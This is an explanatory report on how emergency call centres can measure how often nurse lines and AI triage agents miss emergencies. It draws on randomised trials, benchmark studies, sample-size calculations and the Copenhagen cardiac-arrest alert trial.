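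Dispatchers can also overrule a list of eligible codes. At CONFIRE, a dispatch agency in San Bernardino County, California, the computer prompts the dispatcher to transfer any call with an eligible code to a nurse. The dispatcher can refuse but has to choose a reason. One option covers warning signs such as chest pain, shortness of breath and a suspected stroke. Dispatchers chose it for 86 eligible calls in December 2025 and 28 in April 2026, according to the agency's monthly reports, CONFIRE (2025) and CONFIRE (2026). Software that transferred every call with an eligible code would have sent those patients to a nurse.

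### The Washington trial

The evidence from early American nurse lines was encouraging but thin. Kelly, in *Can 911 Triage Nurses Improve Care and Save Money*, wrote that programmes in Reno, Las Vegas and Fort Worth reported no adverse outcomes, but that nobody had run a randomised study. A small programme could easily have no adverse outcomes to report even if its nurses triaged badly. Heartland's nurse line handled 809 patients in its first 21 months, and at the Dallas rate there was about a 60% chance that none of them was critically ill.

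Washington, DC, then ran a randomised trial, which Wilson, Johnson and Hatzimasoura (2024) report in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effects of Nurse-led Triage of 911 Calls*. Dispatchers first checked whether the complaint was on an approved list, which included indigestion, sunburn and flu-like symptoms, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *How nurse-led triage is better connecting DC's 911 callers to appropriate care*. For each eligible call, the dispatcher's computer in effect flipped a coin, then offered either the usual emergency response alone or the choice of a nurse as well. The nurse could send an ambulance, book a ride to a clinic or advise the caller on self-care.

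The trial covered 6,053 calls between April 2018 and March 2019, with 3,030 in the nurse group and 3,023 in the usual-response group. The table combines figures from *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches* (2022) and *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?*, both by The Lab @ DC, the city government's research team. The last two rows cover only the 51% of callers on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

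| Outcome | Usual response | Nurse available |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatched | 97% | 56% |
| Ambulance took the patient to hospital | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department visit for a non-emergency, within 24 hours | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Because chance decided which callers could be diverted to a nurse, the nurses very likely caused the differences. After six months, the researchers found no difference in emergency department or primary care visits.

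The evidence on safety is weaker. The trial's registration, The Lab @ DC's *911 Nurse Triage Line*, lists nine main outcomes. Three are ambulance dispatch, ambulance transport and health spending. The other six are emergency department visits, primary care visits and further 911 calls, each measured at 24 hours and six months. None is a count of deaths or missed emergencies. A further 911 call within 24 hours comes closest, but a caller might ring back because the ride never came, and a patient who has collapsed may not ring at all. Researchers may still have looked for missed emergencies by reviewing individual cases. The McCourt School of Public Policy, where one of the researchers teaches, says the results suggest that nurses can "safely connect callers to more appropriate, timely care".

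Comparing the two groups could have revealed only a very large increase in harm. At the Dallas rate of 0.062%, about two callers in the usual-response group would have had a serious bad outcome, and the nurse group would have needed about ten for the difference to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, the trial would have needed about 38,000 callers in each group, more than 12 times as many as it had. The nurse line handled nearly 75,000 calls in its first six years, but most came after the randomised trial had ended.

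The design could still help a centre estimate how many emergencies an AI diverter misses. Nearly everyone in the usual-response group gets an ambulance, so crews can count the emergencies among eligible callers. The diverted group should contain about the same number. If crews found 200 emergencies in the first group, and the AI sent ambulances to only 150 emergencies in the second, it probably missed about 50. The centre would not have to trace diverted callers, but it would need enough emergencies in each group to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

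### Calls that nurses send back

Nurses and paramedics on Melbourne's phone service assessed cases that the first screen had rated as low-urgency. Between September 2009 and June 2012, they returned 29,579 of these cases (27.6%) for an emergency ambulance. In *The appropriateness of low-acuity cases referred for emergency ambulance dispatch*, Eastwood, Morgans and colleagues (2019) analysed 23,696 of the returned cases. Crews treated 54.0% of these patients, compared with 55.5% of all emergency ambulance patients in the state, and took 82.2% to hospital, compared with 71.1% across the city. By these measures, the returned patients needed an ambulance about as much as other emergency ambulance patients did.

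Most of them were not in immediate danger, however. The most common treatment was pain relief, and phone staff asked for lights and siren in only 1,882 cases (7.9%), for problems such as acute chest pain or severe difficulty breathing. These cases are the clearest signs of under-triage by the first screen, because the patients could otherwise have waited up to an hour. They made up about 1.8% of all cases staff assessed, nearly 30 times the Dallas rate, but the Melbourne rate counts emergencies that a nurse or paramedic suspected by phone, while the Dallas rate counts critical illness that crews recorded.

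CONFIRE's reports follow callers a step further, to those who ended up with no ambulance.

| Calls transferred to a nurse | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers | 751 | 679 |
| Ended before the assessment was complete | 181* | 111 |
| Returned as an emergency during the assessment | * | 14 |
| Returned as an emergency after the assessment | 97 | 89 |
| Not an emergency, but the patient had no other transport, so an ambulance went | 338 | 347 |
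| No ambulance | 132 | 118 |

*\* In December, CONFIRE counted emergencies declared during the assessment together with hang-ups and lost connections. The December rows add up to three fewer than the total.*

In April, nurses sent back 103 calls as emergencies, 18% of those that did not end early. They judged that another 465 callers did not need an emergency response, but only 118 of these went without an ambulance. Nurses told 275 callers to seek emergency care as soon as possible by other means, and only four to look after themselves. CONFIRE cannot check whether callers follow the advice.

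Ambulance crews went to 347 patients whom a nurse had just judged not to be emergencies, because the patients had no ride. The agency could use these existing visits to check how often the nurses were wrong. The result wouldn't apply to everyone, because people without a car may be older or poorer than other callers.

### Why returned calls are only a partial check

Each returned call gives the centre a second opinion on the first screen within minutes. If a centre let AI choose which callers go to the nurse and the share of returned calls then jumped, that would be an early warning that the AI was choosing badly.

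A return to emergency dispatch does not confirm that the patient had an emergency, though. In April, CONFIRE's nurses returned 89 patients after a full assessment, and ambulances took only 61 of them to hospital. Some of the other 28 may have needed treatment at home, and some returns were probably precautionary.

More importantly, returned calls exclude every emergency that the nurse also missed. Suppose the first screen wrongly sends 100 emergencies to the nurse line. A careful nurse might recognise 90 of them and a hurried one 60. Judged by returned calls, the first screen would seem to have missed a third fewer emergencies with the hurried nurse, even though it made the same 100 mistakes. Similarly, if an AI agent replaced the nurse, a fall in returned calls could mean either that the first screen had improved or that the agent was missing more emergencies than the nurse did.

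Callers who leave before the nurse finishes are also missing from the count of returns. In April, CONFIRE had 111 of these callers and 103 returned emergencies. In October 2025, it recorded 126 of 538 transfers as hang-ups, lost connections or emergencies declared mid-call. Some callers may have hung up because they felt better or lost patience, and others because the patient got worse and they wanted to dial 911 again. The centre can't tell which unless someone rings them back or searches for a second call.

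### Emergencies that nurses missed

Hospital records can reveal some of the emergencies that returned calls leave out. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked 98,946 NHS 111 calls in England to hospital data. Staff without clinical training assessed the callers first, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, assessed them again.

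Hospitals admitted 7,931 of the patients within 24 hours of the second assessment. Clinicians had rated 1,477 of these (18.6%) as able to wait more than six hours. The first screen had rated only about 6% of the admitted patients that low, so the clinicians under-triaged roughly three times as many. The abstract gives the 1,477 patients as 1.5% of all calls, not as a share of those admitted.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. The study covered calls passed to them because the first screen had found an urgent need, so it left out most of the patients whom that screen had wrongly told to look after themselves. Admission is also a loose standard, since 63.4% of the 1,477 patients went home within a day. But the clinicians did little better by a stricter standard, the emergency department's own rating of urgency. Emergency departments rated 3,003 patients as needing immediate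 or very urgent care, and clinicians had judged that 493 of them (16.4%) could wait more than six hours.

The clinicians sent far fewer people to urgent care, rating 19,984 callers as needing care within two hours, compared with 70,428 at the first screen. A second assessment can therefore undo a correct decision as well as catch a wrong one, so it is a mistake to treat the nurse purely as a safety net behind an AI screen.

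Reviewers who listened to recordings found fewer errors. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 doctors assessed 1,294 calls to Danish out-of-hours services. They judged that nurses using decision-support software had under-triaged 3.7% of their calls in a way that mattered clinically, compared with 7.3% for family doctors. These are shares of all calls, so they can't be compared with the English miss rates. Reviewers also can't detect illnesses from symptoms that callers never described.

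Nurses also vary greatly in how often they under-triage. After adjusting for patient and call type, Sexton and colleagues estimated that the odds of under-triaging a patient who was later admitted were about 16 times as high for clinicians near the top of the range as for those near the bottom. An AI agent could therefore miss fewer emergencies than the average nurse at a centre but more than the best nurses there.

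## Testing an AI system before it diverts calls

A centre can learn much about an AI agent's miss rate before the agent diverts anyone. Tests usually run from the cheapest to the most realistic: written cases, simulated callers, recordings of past calls, live calls that the system processes in the background, and a limited launch in which people check its decisions. Most recent tests of language models have used only written cases or simulated callers.

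### Written cases

A written case describes a patient, and experts decide beforehand how urgently that patient needs help. Researchers can run hundreds of cases in a day, include rare conditions and change one detail at a time. But the person who wrote the case has already chosen the relevant facts and left out the rest, so the test leaves out the work of getting those facts from a caller.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, which then ran on GPT-5-mini. Each case had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a friend's reassurance or an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. The service had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency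 department immediately. It recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 33 of its 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6%).

Those 64 answers came from only four cases, covering two conditions, each with and without test results. An asthma attack that an inhaler had failed to relieve accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. In a side test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the service missed none in 128 answers. Pooling these with the main cases would have given an overall miss rate of 17% (33 of 192).

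In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 cases, without the variants, on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 8 of 48 answers (17%), all about the asthma patient without test results. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in patients' language and let the models reply freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter. Free replies can also reduce under-triage. In an earlier test with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

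In the free-text misses, the chatbot typically advised the patient to see a doctor that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models acting as judges scored this as the less urgent option. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that such a reply opens a conversation, and a physician who checked two of the replies considered both safe. That defence is reasonable for a chatbot that the patient can keep talking to, but weaker for an agent that texts a link and ends the call, because nobody finds out what the glucose reading was. A centre can avoid the problem by scoring what the system does with the call (transfer it, send help or divert it) rather than how it words the advice.

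Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their retest doesn't show that the service triages correctly. Their physician also disagreed with the three who set the original standard about whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department. If the original three were right, the 51.6% is good evidence that the service mishandled one kind of asthma attack. The figure doesn't reliably show what share of all emergencies the service would miss. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 12.5% for OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, on the same cases.

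Their own test covered a wider range of emergencies. They gave 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, a psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned each into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency messages (5.5%), each time by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Over-triage made up 763 of their 786 errors.

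The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most, and an agent that over-triages heavily diverts few calls. But the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in their thresholds between levels. Part of the difference in their error rates may therefore come from these thresholds, which a centre can adjust. The messages also had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed for the decision, while few callers in a crisis would explain themselves so fully.

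In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) use a fixed rule, rather than the language model, to make the final decision. GPT-5.2 reads a nurse's intake note, picks one of 314 commercial guidelines for telephone nurses, and answers the guideline's questions with yes or no. The questions run from most to least urgent, and the rule applies the advice attached to the first "yes", so a reviewer can see which question determined the advice.

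On 566 invented notes, the system under-triaged 4% and over-triaged 2%, compared with 10% and 44% for GPT-5.2 without the guidelines. These are percentages of all the notes, so they are not miss rates. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. When the researchers pasted it into the prompt and let GPT-5.2 choose, the model under-triaged 5% and over-triaged 4%.

Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the test was circular, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each note to test a particular question in the guidelines. Accuracy was 95% on those notes, but 41% and 58% on two sets of cases from other researchers. In the 41% set, more than half of the errors were cases where the system found no "yes" answer and gave no advice. A centre could make those errors fairly harmless by sending every such call to a dispatcher.

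More dangerously, the system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. That makes sense for a nurse's finished note, but the system would count a caller who hasn't yet mentioned chest pain as having none. The researchers are developing a version that can ask about missing information.

If a written test uses several urgency levels, evaluators also need to work out which patients would be diverted. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two patient-facing triage tools, PLT and rPLT, on 10,030 emergency-department cases. PLT rated 67.1% of the most urgent patients too low, and rPLT 85.1%. Both rates are high, but PLT nearly always rated these patients just one level too low, while rPLT rated 45.1% of them at least two levels too low. If a centre sent an ambulance to everyone rated in the top two levels and diverted the rest, it would divert about 9% of the patients who belonged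 in those levels using PLT, and about 41% using rPLT.

### Simulated callers

A simulated caller can answer questions, so the test covers the system's interview as well as its triage decision. The Stockholm researchers hired actors to phone dispatchers, but language models can now play the caller far more cheaply.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play both caller and dispatcher in 100 simulated emergency calls. The six types of caller included a bystander who did not know the patient, several people calling at once, and someone who spoke little of the dispatcher's language. Four physicians rated the conversations and judged that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of calls and gave advice in 91%. They did not count missed emergencies, so the study can't show how often the dispatcher model would have diverted an emergency such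 as a stroke.

Both models also drew on the same reference material about 32 complaints, and the researchers modelled the caller's speech on only five real 911 transcripts. A simulated caller who describes symptoms the way the dispatcher's handbook does is probably easier to triage than a real caller. Li and colleagues add that a simulation cannot fully reproduce background noise or extreme distress. A centre would get a harder test by using simulated callers that the agent's supplier did not help write.

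*ELICITED* tests a model's questions separately from its triage decision, using 4,041 simulated triage conversations based on emergency-department records. When 11 models read the finished conversations, each gave between 34% and 62% of patients a less urgent level than the hospital had recorded. GPT-5.6 did so for 37% and Claude Fable 5 for 41%. Many of these errors were off by only one level, and these two models made fewer large errors than several of the others.

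The benchmark also tests whether a model's stated confidence is lower when it makes a severe error. For most models with enough severe errors to judge, confidence was at least as high on those errors as on correct answers. It was lower on severe errors for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so a rule that passes low-confidence calls to a dispatcher might catch some of those errors. The same rule would have caught none of the 23 misses in the psychiatric test, where the chatbots reported high confidence in every miss and in 95.6% of rated answers overall. Before relying on such a rule, a centre should count how many misses the rule catches in the centre's own test calls.

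Conversations also test how the agent handles callers who may mention the emergency late, which written cases hide. After two exchanges, the simulated patients in *ELICITED* had disclosed only about 19% of what they could report, rising to 53% after six. Real callers will differ, but an agent that offers a text link after the first sentence is deciding with very little information. A good test script might have a caller report a badly parked car, accept the link, and then add that the driver is slumped over the wheel. The tester should check whether the agent is still processing speech at that point. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend fixing the patient's answers in advance, so that each model can ask its own questions but has the same facts to find.

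### Replaying recorded calls

Recorded calls let the centre test the system on real callers, and for older calls it may already know the outcomes. The recordings should come from a later period than the training data, because callers, protocols and illnesses change. Spangler and colleagues tested their 2019 model on Swedish records from after the training period, and it did about as well as their checks within the training years had suggested.

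Calls from another region are a harder test for a model. The Swedish model relied on 59 complaint categories and 1,592 question-and-answer combinations from a questionnaire that only four regions used, so a centre with a different protocol could not feed its own records directly into the model. The researchers also excluded 10,028 of the 23,623 records from the test year (42%), including 2,461 because no ambulance had taken the patient to hospital.

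The Swedish test used dispatchers' notes, so it could not reveal mistakes in speech recognition. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *InTriage*, worked with about 40 hours of real telephone recordings in Singapore. Their software transcribes a call, extracts the key facts with a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) and suggests a priority to the dispatcher. The usual measure of transcription is

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{\text{wrong words}+\text{missing words}+\text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

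The word error rate ranged from 10.6% to 15.3% across the four sets of emergency calls. In one call about a car crash, the dispatcher asked whether there was any blood, and the caller answered "oh, on my head". The software transcribed "oh" as "no", recorded that there was no bleeding, and lowered the call's priority by one level.

The word error rate gives a misheard "no" the same weight as a misheard "um". A centre should therefore also count errors in the words that decide a call's priority, such as "no", "breathing" and "chest". It can also run each call through the system twice, first with the software's transcript and then with one corrected by a person. Any extra under-triaged calls in the uncorrected run come from speech recognition. Error rates can differ between accents and languages, so the centre needs these counts for each group of callers.

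He and colleagues report average under-triage of 7.8% for the system and 11.8% for Singapore's dispatchers. Each figure is a simple average over three priority levels, including the lowest, where both rates were zero. Among calls that belonged in the most urgent level, the system under-triaged 22.9% and the dispatchers 34.7%. The system still did better, but training on priorities derived from hospital data may have given it the same kind of advantage the Swedish model had.

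*InTriage* is the only language-model test in the table below that used real emergency calls.

| Test | Material | Real emergency calls? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 written cases | No | ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | The same 60 cases | No | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
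| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 112 written cases | No | 15 models from eight companies |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | 566 written intake notes | No | GPT-5.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 simulated calls | No | Language models as caller and dispatcher |
| *ELICITED* | 4,041 simulated conversations | No | 11 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 |
| He and colleagues | About 40 hours of recordings | Yes | Llama-3.2-1B, with separate speech recognition |
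| Spangler and colleagues | Dispatch records | Yes, but no audio | Decision trees, no language model |

Even real recordings test only part of a voice agent, because they contain the dispatcher's questions, not the ones the agent would have asked. The agent may recognise an emergency only because the dispatcher's question brought it out. Replay can still help with emergencies that callers mention late. The centre can feed the system the first 20 seconds of each call, then the first 40, and so on, to find out whether it would have diverted the caller before the emergency came up.

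### Silent running

During silent running, the system processes live calls but nobody sees its output, and dispatchers handle the calls as usual. The test includes current callers, phone lines and background noise without putting anyone at extra risk, and it shows whether the software can keep up on a busy night. On an emergency line, crews visit many of the patients whom the system would have diverted, so the centre can learn what was wrong with them. Crews rarely visit people who call a non-emergency line, so the centre has to trace a random sample of those callers to avoid verification bias.

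Keeping the output hidden could delay help when the system flags an emergency that the dispatcher has missed. The centre should decide beforehand whether a supervisor may step in. If so, the software should store its own output and the dispatcher's original priority before anyone intervenes, so that the two can still be compared.

Silent testing covers only part of a voice agent's job, because the agent also has to talk to callers. The agent can process a conversation that a dispatcher is leading, which tests how it classifies callers' answers but not the questions it would ask. Silent testing also doesn't show how dispatchers would respond to an alert. That requires a randomised trial.

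### A staged start with human checks

A centre can learn how callers react to a machine only by letting them talk to one. It can limit the risk by starting with a single type of call, such as questions about office hours, at quiet times when a dispatcher can listen to every conversation and take over. Later, the system could finish calls alone, with a dispatcher reviewing each one within minutes and ringing back if something sounds wrong. The centre can then review only a random sample and add other types of calls one at a time. Throughout, it still has to find out what happened to some of the callers.

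The test needs a rule for counting callers who hang up before the agent decides whether to transfer them. Suppose that 100 callers have an emergency. The agent transfers 90 and diverts four, and the other six hang up before it decides. The miss rate is 4.3% (4 of 94) if the centre excludes the hang-ups and 10% (10 of 100) if it counts them as misses. The true figure may lie in between, because some of the six may have hung up to dial 911, an instruction included in many greetings. Checking whether the six called again would narrow the range.

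People also hang up while waiting for a human. The centre could test whether the agent makes this better or worse by sending each non-emergency call at random to either the agent or the old queue. It would then compare how many callers with emergencies in the two groups reached a dispatcher, and how quickly.

### How many emergencies a test needs

A system that misses nothing in a test may still miss emergencies later. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of getting through *n* separate emergencies without a miss is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the rule of three:

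$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero misses among 300 emergencies therefore rules out a miss rate above 1%, with 95% confidence. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, about 3.7/*n*.) If 1 call in 100 is an emergency, the centre needs 30,000 calls to get 300 emergencies. The Salt Lake Valley centre's non-emergency lines would supply that many calls in about 18 days, while Brown County, Wisconsin, would need almost ten weeks. Both centres would then have to identify the emergencies among those calls.

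Each miss raises the number of calls required. The centre has to choose a row of this table before the test, because adding calls after every miss until the system passes would make the result too favourable.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to rule out a miss rate above 1% | Calls, if 1 in 100 is an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 77,500 |

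A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within the 1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 300 emergencies. The limit is also much stricter than what human dispatchers achieve, given that those in Yorkshire missed 5% of emergencies on the 999 line. A centre could rule out a miss rate above 5% with about 340 emergencies and up to ten misses.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of the under-triage rate. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers about breathing problems, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Even if all 50 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5's rate would run from about 2% to 19%.

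The emergencies also have to be separate cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues' 64 emergency answers came from four cases, so they carry much less information than answers about 64 different patients would. The 415 emergency messages in the psychiatric test came from 28 cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for this repetition and got an interval of 1.8% to 15.9% for the miss rate. Treating all 415 messages as independent would have given roughly 4% to 8%.

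### Enriched samples

A centre can avoid checking 30,000 calls by building an enriched sample, which contains a much larger share of emergencies than the live line. The sample could include, for example, 300 past emergencies and 300 other calls. The table shows the results that would be expected for a system that misses 5% of emergencies and correctly diverts 80% of the other calls.

| | Enriched sample | Live line |
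|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 300 | 300 |
| Other calls | 300 | 29,700 |
| Missed emergencies | 15 | 15 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| False omission rate | 5.9% | 0.06% |
| Share of undiverted calls that were emergencies | 83% | 5% |

The figures in the last two rows do not apply to live calls. In the test, 83% of the calls reaching dispatchers were emergencies, but on the live line only 285 of 6,225, or about 5%, would be. The centre should recalculate both figures using the share of live calls that are emergencies.

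The miss rate measured in testing applies to live calls only if the test emergencies resemble the ones the system will face. The centre should therefore find test emergencies through hospital and death records, which include those that dispatchers under-triaged, rather than through the dispatchers' codes. For a voice agent on a non-emergency line, the best test cases are emergencies that came in on that line.

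### What to fix before the test starts

A centre should write and publish a plan that sets the pass mark before it sees the results. If it chooses the mark afterwards, it can nearly always find one that the system meets.

The plan has to define the reference standard, including the time window and how to count callers nobody can trace. Missing results can matter even in a computer test. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not get an answer for five of their 420 emergency messages, and counting those five as misses would have raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 6.7%.

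The centre should set the threshold on one set of calls and measure the miss rate on another. Spangler and colleagues suggest a sensitivity of about 95% for directing patients elsewhere, a figure taken from American trauma guidance. The centre should also freeze the model version, prompt and speech software, because results for the ChatGPT Health cases shifted a lot on retesting when only the wording and answer format changed. After any update, it should at least repeat the test on recorded calls.

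The test plan needs a maximum miss rate for each time-critical condition and a separate sample of calls for each one. If the system caught all 60 strokes in a sample, the centre could rule out a miss rate above 5% for stroke with about 95% confidence. If 1 call in 2,000 is a stroke, collecting 60 strokes would take about 120,000 live calls, so most centres would have to use recordings. The same calculation applies to any group of callers that the centre wants to audit separately for bias.

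Finally, the staged start needs a stopping rule. Suppose the centre will accept a miss rate of up to 5%. It could pause the system as soon as it finds a sixth miss among the first 50 emergencies. A system with a true miss rate of 5% would trigger that pause by chance about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% would trigger it about 78% of the time. Good early results don't justify ending the checks, because 20 emergencies without a miss are still consistent with a true rate as high as about 14%.

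Some errors, such as sending a cardiac arrest call to a web form, should stop the system even if they happen only once. The plan should name who can switch the system off at any hour, and the centre needs enough dispatchers on duty to take the calls when that happens.

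## What dispatchers do with the AI's advice

If a tool only advises, the dispatcher can still send help to a caller whom the tool would have diverted. The dispatcher can also ignore a correct warning, or divert someone because the tool suggested it. The miss rate that matters to callers is therefore that of the dispatcher and the tool together, which can be very different from the tool's own.

There is little evidence on what dispatchers do with the AI's advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and found only two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden. Neither trial tested a tool that suggests diverting callers.

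### The joint miss rate

Suppose a tool reads the live transcript and prompts the dispatcher to divert calls that seem non-urgent. The centre can miss an emergency in two ways. The tool may wrongly prompt a diversion and the dispatcher accept it, or the tool may show no prompt and the dispatcher divert the caller anyway. Adding the two gives

$$\text{joint miss rate}=q\,a+(1-q)\,u$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the tool wrongly prompts the dispatcher to divert an emergency, $a$ is the chance that the dispatcher accepts that prompt, and $u$ is the chance that the dispatcher diverts an emergency when the tool gives no prompt.

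The numbers in this example are invented. The tool wrongly prompts dispatchers to divert 100 out of 1,000 emergencies, and they accept 60 of those prompts. They also divert 18 (2%) of the other 900 emergencies without a prompt. In total, they wrongly divert 78 emergencies, or 7.8%.

To judge the tool, the centre also needs to know what dispatchers would have done without it. The 100 emergencies the tool missed are probably harder than average, so suppose that dispatchers working alone would have diverted 20 of them, along with the same 18 of the others. Their miss rate would then be 3.8%, and adding the tool would have roughly doubled it.

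| Wrong prompts that dispatchers accept | Missed emergencies per 1,000 | Compared with dispatchers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 10 fewer |
| 20% | 38 | the same |
| 60% | 78 | 40 more |
| 90% | 108 | 70 more |

In the last row, the dispatcher and the tool together miss more than the 100 emergencies the tool would miss alone, because the dispatcher accepts nearly all of the tool's mistakes and adds some more.

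Multiplying the two miss rates, 10% and 3.8%, can understate how many emergencies are missed despite a human check. A supplier might use the result, about 0.4%, to argue that the tool is safe because both it and the dispatcher would have to fail. That figure is a twentieth of the 7.8% in the example, but it assumes that the dispatcher never diverts a caller without a prompt, that the prompt doesn't influence the dispatcher, and that different calls are hard for each. Data from Copenhagen show that the last assumption can be badly wrong.

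### Calls that mislead both the dispatcher and the model

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran software from the Danish company Corti on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. The software transcribed each call and classified it as a cardiac arrest or not. The table shows the 918 arrests in the analysis.

| | Model recognised the arrest | Model missed it | Total |
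|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised it | 655 | 10 | 665 |
| Dispatcher missed it | 117 | 136 | 253 |
| Total | 772 | 146 | 918 |

The model and the dispatchers missed 136 of the same arrests, compared with about 40 expected if their errors had been independent. Dispatchers recognised 85% of the arrests that the model caught but only 7% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup for the model. The model was a better backup, catching 46% of the arrests that dispatchers missed.

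One reason for the overlap is that the dispatchers and the model both depended on what the caller could tell them. When the caller was beside the patient, dispatchers recognised 78% of arrests and the model 87%. When the caller couldn't get to the patient, the figures fell to 25% and 43%, though there were only 44 such calls. The model also processed the dispatcher's half of the conversation, so it may sometimes have detected an arrest from the dispatcher's questions or instructions, which would increase the overlap.

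In *When the machine is wrong*, Nikolaj Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) later looked at cardiac arrests the model had missed in live use. Callers described a different condition in 31% of these cases and said the patient was breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%, all of which can mislead a dispatcher too.

### The Copenhagen trial

The first randomised trial of AI advice during emergency calls tested the same model from September 2018 to December 2019. The model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, and when the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. A dispatcher who accepted the alert was supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

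*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) randomised 5,242 calls in which the model suspected an arrest. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half, while the software recorded but hid it in the rest. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest registry to identify the real arrests. After they excluded several types of call, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls where someone had already started resuscitation, 654 arrests remained.

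| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model made little or no difference to what dispatchers recognised, even though it was more sensitive than they were. Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of 1,110 arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

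Alerts may still be useful despite this result. The 95% interval for the difference in recognition runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but an improvement that large was impossible because dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without seeing the alert. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. They missed 22, so the alerts may have prevented about eight misses, though they may also have prevented none.

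Dispatchers had a good reason to be sceptical. Of the 2,581 alerts they could see, 2,122 (82%) were false alarms. Had they acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and siren by 2.7%, which seems justified by the extra arrests recognised. But the dispatcher sees one alert at a time, and most of them are wrong. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out, so a dispatcher couldn't check what had triggered one. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have given dispatchers more training.

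The trial randomised only calls with an alert, so it provides no evidence about the arrests the model missed, about 15% of the total. In those calls, a dispatcher who is used to alerts might take a blank screen as a sign that there is no arrest. Any such effect would be stronger in routine use than in the trial, where dispatchers knew that the software might be hiding an alert or not running.

The restriction to calls with an alert also explains why dispatchers who weren't shown the alerts recognised a much higher share of arrests in the trial (90.5%) than dispatchers did across all calls (77.5%). Dispatchers can usually recognise the arrests that trigger the model.

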